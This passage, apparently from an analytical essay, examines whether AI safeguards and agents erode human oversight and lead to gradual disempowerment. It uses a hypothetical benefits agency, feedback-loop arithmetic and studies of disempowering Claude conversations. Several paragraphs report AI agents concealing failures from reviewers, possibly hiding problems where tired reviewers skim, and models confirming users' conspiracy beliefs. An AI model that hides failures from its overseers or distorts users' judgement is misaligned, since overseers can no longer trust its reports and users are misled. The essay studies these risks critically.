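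If Mitchell and colleagues are right, safeguards that rely on a person's attention, such as approval prompts, become less effective with use. That supports the prediction that checking will decline, but it makes other safeguards less likely to be the cause of the decline. A classifier that removed most of the prompts might even slow it.

They consider the objection that these effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep track of a plan with many steps. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. The difference between the tasks is a good reason to doubt the comparison. Their brain-scan evidence is weaker because it comes from people writing essays with AI, and reduced brain connectivity during an assisted task does not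 show that someone has become worse at supervising an agent.

A more serious objection is that AI might displace people whether or not safeguards exist, because people are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more control, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. On this view, a company without a classifier would also stop reading commands, and would have more accidents. Many developers turned off Claude Code's permission checks, which is some evidence for this.

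Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency cuts its reviewers from 100 to 20 to save money, and that a new safeguard leads the remaining 20 to do half as much checking. The agency has lost the work of 90 reviewers, 80 because of the cuts and 10 because of the safeguard. Removing the safeguard would restore at most a ninth of the lost checking, and the agency would lose whatever the safeguard catches.

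But cost and safeguards are partly connected causes. The agency might not have dared to dismiss 80 reviewers if its software had lacked safeguards, because ministers or courts would have objected. An automated safeguard could provide the same false reassurance that Green attributes to human review. Some of the 80 dismissals would then be due to the safeguard, though no study has measured how often this happens.

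### Which checking protects human influence

Most of the measured decline is in error detection, such as noticing a gauge reading or a dangerous command. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends more on people's ability to contest decisions, which can remain when error detection declines. For example, soldiers who rely on a computer to monitor their equipment can still refuse to fire on a crowd.

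In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. Someone who navigates by GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, has not lost any power over their own life.

Four researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had a Claude model rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. In serious cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote personal messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

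The table combines the severe rates from Anthropic's summary with the paper's figures for conversations with signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret. These signs could appear in conversations rated moderate or severe.

| What the conversation could do | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Replace the user's moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
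| Replace the user's own decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The true rates could be higher, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. They could also be lower, because when a problem is this rare, a few false alarms can make up much of the total. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the cases it found. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this does not rule out an error rate that small.

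About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Most of the evidence on how people check AI agents comes from software development, where people showed the least sign of surrendering their own judgement. Users also usually asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "what should I do?"

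The study provides little support for the idea that safeguards cause people to give up influence, because it does not compare conversations with and without a safeguard, or Claude's advice with what the same people would have heard from a friend. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that private conversations could affect institutions if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. They accept that gradual disempowerment could also happen without much distortion of individual judgement.

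A better reason to think the lost checking matters is that reading a file often serves two purposes. An official who checks it for mistakes may also discover that the rule being applied is bad.

### A benefits agency with a fairness check

An agency might use software to decide claims for help with rent and have officials review the refusals. It might then add an automated fairness check that compares refusal rates between ethnic groups and between men and women. The check holds back decisions if the rates for any two groups differ by more than two percentage points.

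The check can find patterns that officials would be unlikely to notice, however carefully they read individual files. Suppose the software refuses 12% of claims from one group and 16% from another. An official who sees 100 claims from each group would see about 12 and 16 refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 20,000 claims from each group, the same gap in rates would be far too large to put down to chance.

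Now suppose the ministry orders the agency to refuse every claim whose documents arrive more than 14 days late. Refusals rise from 10% to 16% in every group, so the fairness check shows no gap, and the software is applying the rule correctly. But people whose documents were late because they were in hospital or their post went astray cannot pay their rent. Several people could still notice this harm.

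| Who might notice | What they would see | What they could do | How the fairness check might affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Hospital letters and proof of late post, if they open the files | Ask for exceptions or object to the rule | They may open fewer files that have passed |
| Refused claimants | Their own case | Appeal | They may take "fair" to mean "correct" |
| Welfare advisers | Many similar refusals | Support appeals and alert journalists | Probably little |
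| Auditors | The rise from 10% to 16% | Demand an explanation | They may accept the passed check as a sign that all is well |
| Legislators | Complaints and overall figures | Change the rule | They may ask fewer questions about the software |

The officials are valuable because they see the reasons for late documents early, across many cases, and from inside the agency. If they stopped reading, advisers would probably still discover the problem, but later. At 20,000 claims a month, the new rule causes 1,200 extra refusals a month. If it took six months instead of one to report the problem, another 6,000 people would be refused.

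An official who notices the problem also needs a way to act on it. If the software allows no exceptions and managers ignore objections, reading every file would change nothing. In that case, the agency had lost most of its ability to contest the rule internally before it installed the fairness check.

The agency could reduce the risk with little effort by describing what the check does. The label "Refusal rates compared between groups; rule not assessed" is less reassuring than "fair". The agency could also have officials read a random sample of refusals each month and report on the rule as well as on the software's mistakes. If it instead dismissed the officials, only outsiders would be left to object, and they would have to piece together from scattered complaints what an official could have read in the files.

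Even then, the result would be a bad policy in one agency, which a legislature could reverse. Lasting disempowerment would require the courts, the press and elections to fail as well. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen by describing how losses spread between the economy, culture and the state, but nothing in the agency's fairness check would cause it.

### What could take the place of lost checking

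A good safeguard could strengthen human influence by freeing people's attention for larger decisions. An official who no longer has to look for gaps between groups could spend that time asking whether the 14-day rule makes sense. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend having machines check whatever requires no judgement and limiting what agents may do alone, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need them.

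People have never been able to supervise everything done on their behalf, and they do not need to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, people have more influence when an agency's officials read a tenth of the files but can get a bad rule changed than when they read every file but are ignored.

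But nothing ensures that people will use the saved time this way. When open-source projects adopted automatic tests, reviewers discussed proposed changes less, and there was no sign that they had moved on to harder questions. An agency short of money would probably fill its officials' saved time with more cases. The objection is therefore strongest where an employer sets the time aside and gives people the power to act on what they find.

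Mitchell and colleagues think better tools and more transparency would help but would not solve the problem, because explanations have to be read by someone alert enough to judge them and can make people trust a system too much. They argue that no interface can make up for exhausted reviewers or targets that reward fast approval. They want employers to remove such targets and ensure that reviewers do not benefit personally from approving the AI's work.

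Legal rights are a different kind of replacement for vigilance, because they can protect people who are not vigilant at all. For example, a claimant who is too ill to read a refusal letter may benefit from a ruling that someone else won. The people hurt most by a bad policy often have the least time and energy to fight it, so a right that courts enforce for everyone may protect them better than a general habit of questioning decisions.

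Such a right can remain effective even if people become much less vigilant. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people, each decides independently whether to appeal, and one successful appeal would overturn the rule for all of them.

| Chance that a refused claimant appeals | Expected appeals | Chance of at least one appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
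| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

After a tenfold fall in vigilance, the rule is still more likely than not to be challenged, but a second tenfold fall removes most of the protection. The calculation overstates the protection, because a real appeal can fail, or succeed without changing anyone else's case. The right also does little for people harmed before the ruling unless the court orders the agency to reopen their claims.

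Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that procedures for contesting decisions would fail when people most needed them, because they depend on auditors, experts and institutions with enough standing to mount a challenge, which Sahoo expects to have withered by then. This prediction is a reason to fund legal aid and independent auditors as well as to write rights into law, though it is not evidence that such auditors, experts and institutions are disappearing.

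People might also resist disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used a strike and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

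One mechanism he describes is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. It closely resembles control aversion, so the disposition that makes some people resent a compulsory review could also make them resist control by AI.

Jedlička's critique gives good reason to think that something would replace the lost checking somewhere. But he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolted. People also organise against harms they can see, such as losing their jobs, but claimants may not know that officials have stopped reading their files. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict and suppress unrest before it became effective.

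### Whether the loss feeds on itself

A loss of checking that causes further losses can still level off. Suppose checking falls by 10 units, and each unit lost causes the loss of another half a unit. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. If each unit lost causes a further loss of g units, the total approaches 10/(1 − g), so it approaches 100 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the loss continues until no checking is left. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes would reduce g and could make it negative. If g were −0.3, people would regain some of the lost checking, and the total loss would settle at about 7.7 units.

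The argument therefore needs evidence that the feedback exists and evidence of how strong it is. Nobody appears to have estimated g for any institution.

Mitchell and colleagues fear that careless approvals will shape the next generation of AI through training, though they present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the company that makes the agent counts that approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no one intended this. Such summaries would make the next reviewer less careful. Agents have also been found to conceal failures, and an agent that could predict what a reviewer would skip might hide problems there.

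Sharma and colleagues tested parts of a similar loop in conversations with Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. A company that trained a model directly on such ratings could reward the conversations that misled people most successfully.

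Companies often use a preference model instead, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers generated 32 answers and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. In this test, training would not have corrected the problem or strengthened the loop much. The prompts were artificial, the grading was noisy, and the test did not involve anyone supervising an agent.

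Among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop would produce this trend, but so would a change in who leaves ratings. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users complain about them less, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this view relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. They add that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which gives people fewer chances to correct the models. But this trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals can do less damage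 if they make up less of the training data.

Checking could also decline because organisations stop producing experts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that employers who replace junior staff with AI save money now but lose the people who could later have maintained and governed complex systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related loop, in which firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, invest less in learning it, and so make that outcome more likely. Such a decline is plausible even if nobody is careless. But as experts became scarce, their pay should rise, which would give people a reason to train. Whether that would happen soon enough depends on how long the training takes and whether employers notice the shortage before they need the experts.

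Sahoo offers the most complete account of how a loss of human checking could reinforce itself, though the account is purely theoretical. It describes a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI systems that compete for attention would make crises more prominent, which would worsen "policy myopia", the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible dangers. Institutions would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. After enough crises, they would no longer have people who could plan ahead or challenge the AI's recommendations. The systems would then go on pursuing the values people gave them decades earlier, even after people's values had changed.

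In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with minimum levels of attention for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These dates depend on the strengths assigned to the model's mechanisms, so they are not forecasts for any real government. The simulations show that disempowerment could become irreversible if the feedback were strong enough, as in the simple formula above whenever g reaches 1.

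Sahoo proposes keeping prevention budgets from being spent on emergencies, and requiring people to deliberate over some important decisions even when AI could decide faster. Practice would preserve people's ability to govern, much as flying by hand preserves pilots' skills. But a country that chose slower decisions would put itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any limit on AI's influence, and conclude that such limits will depend on international coordination.
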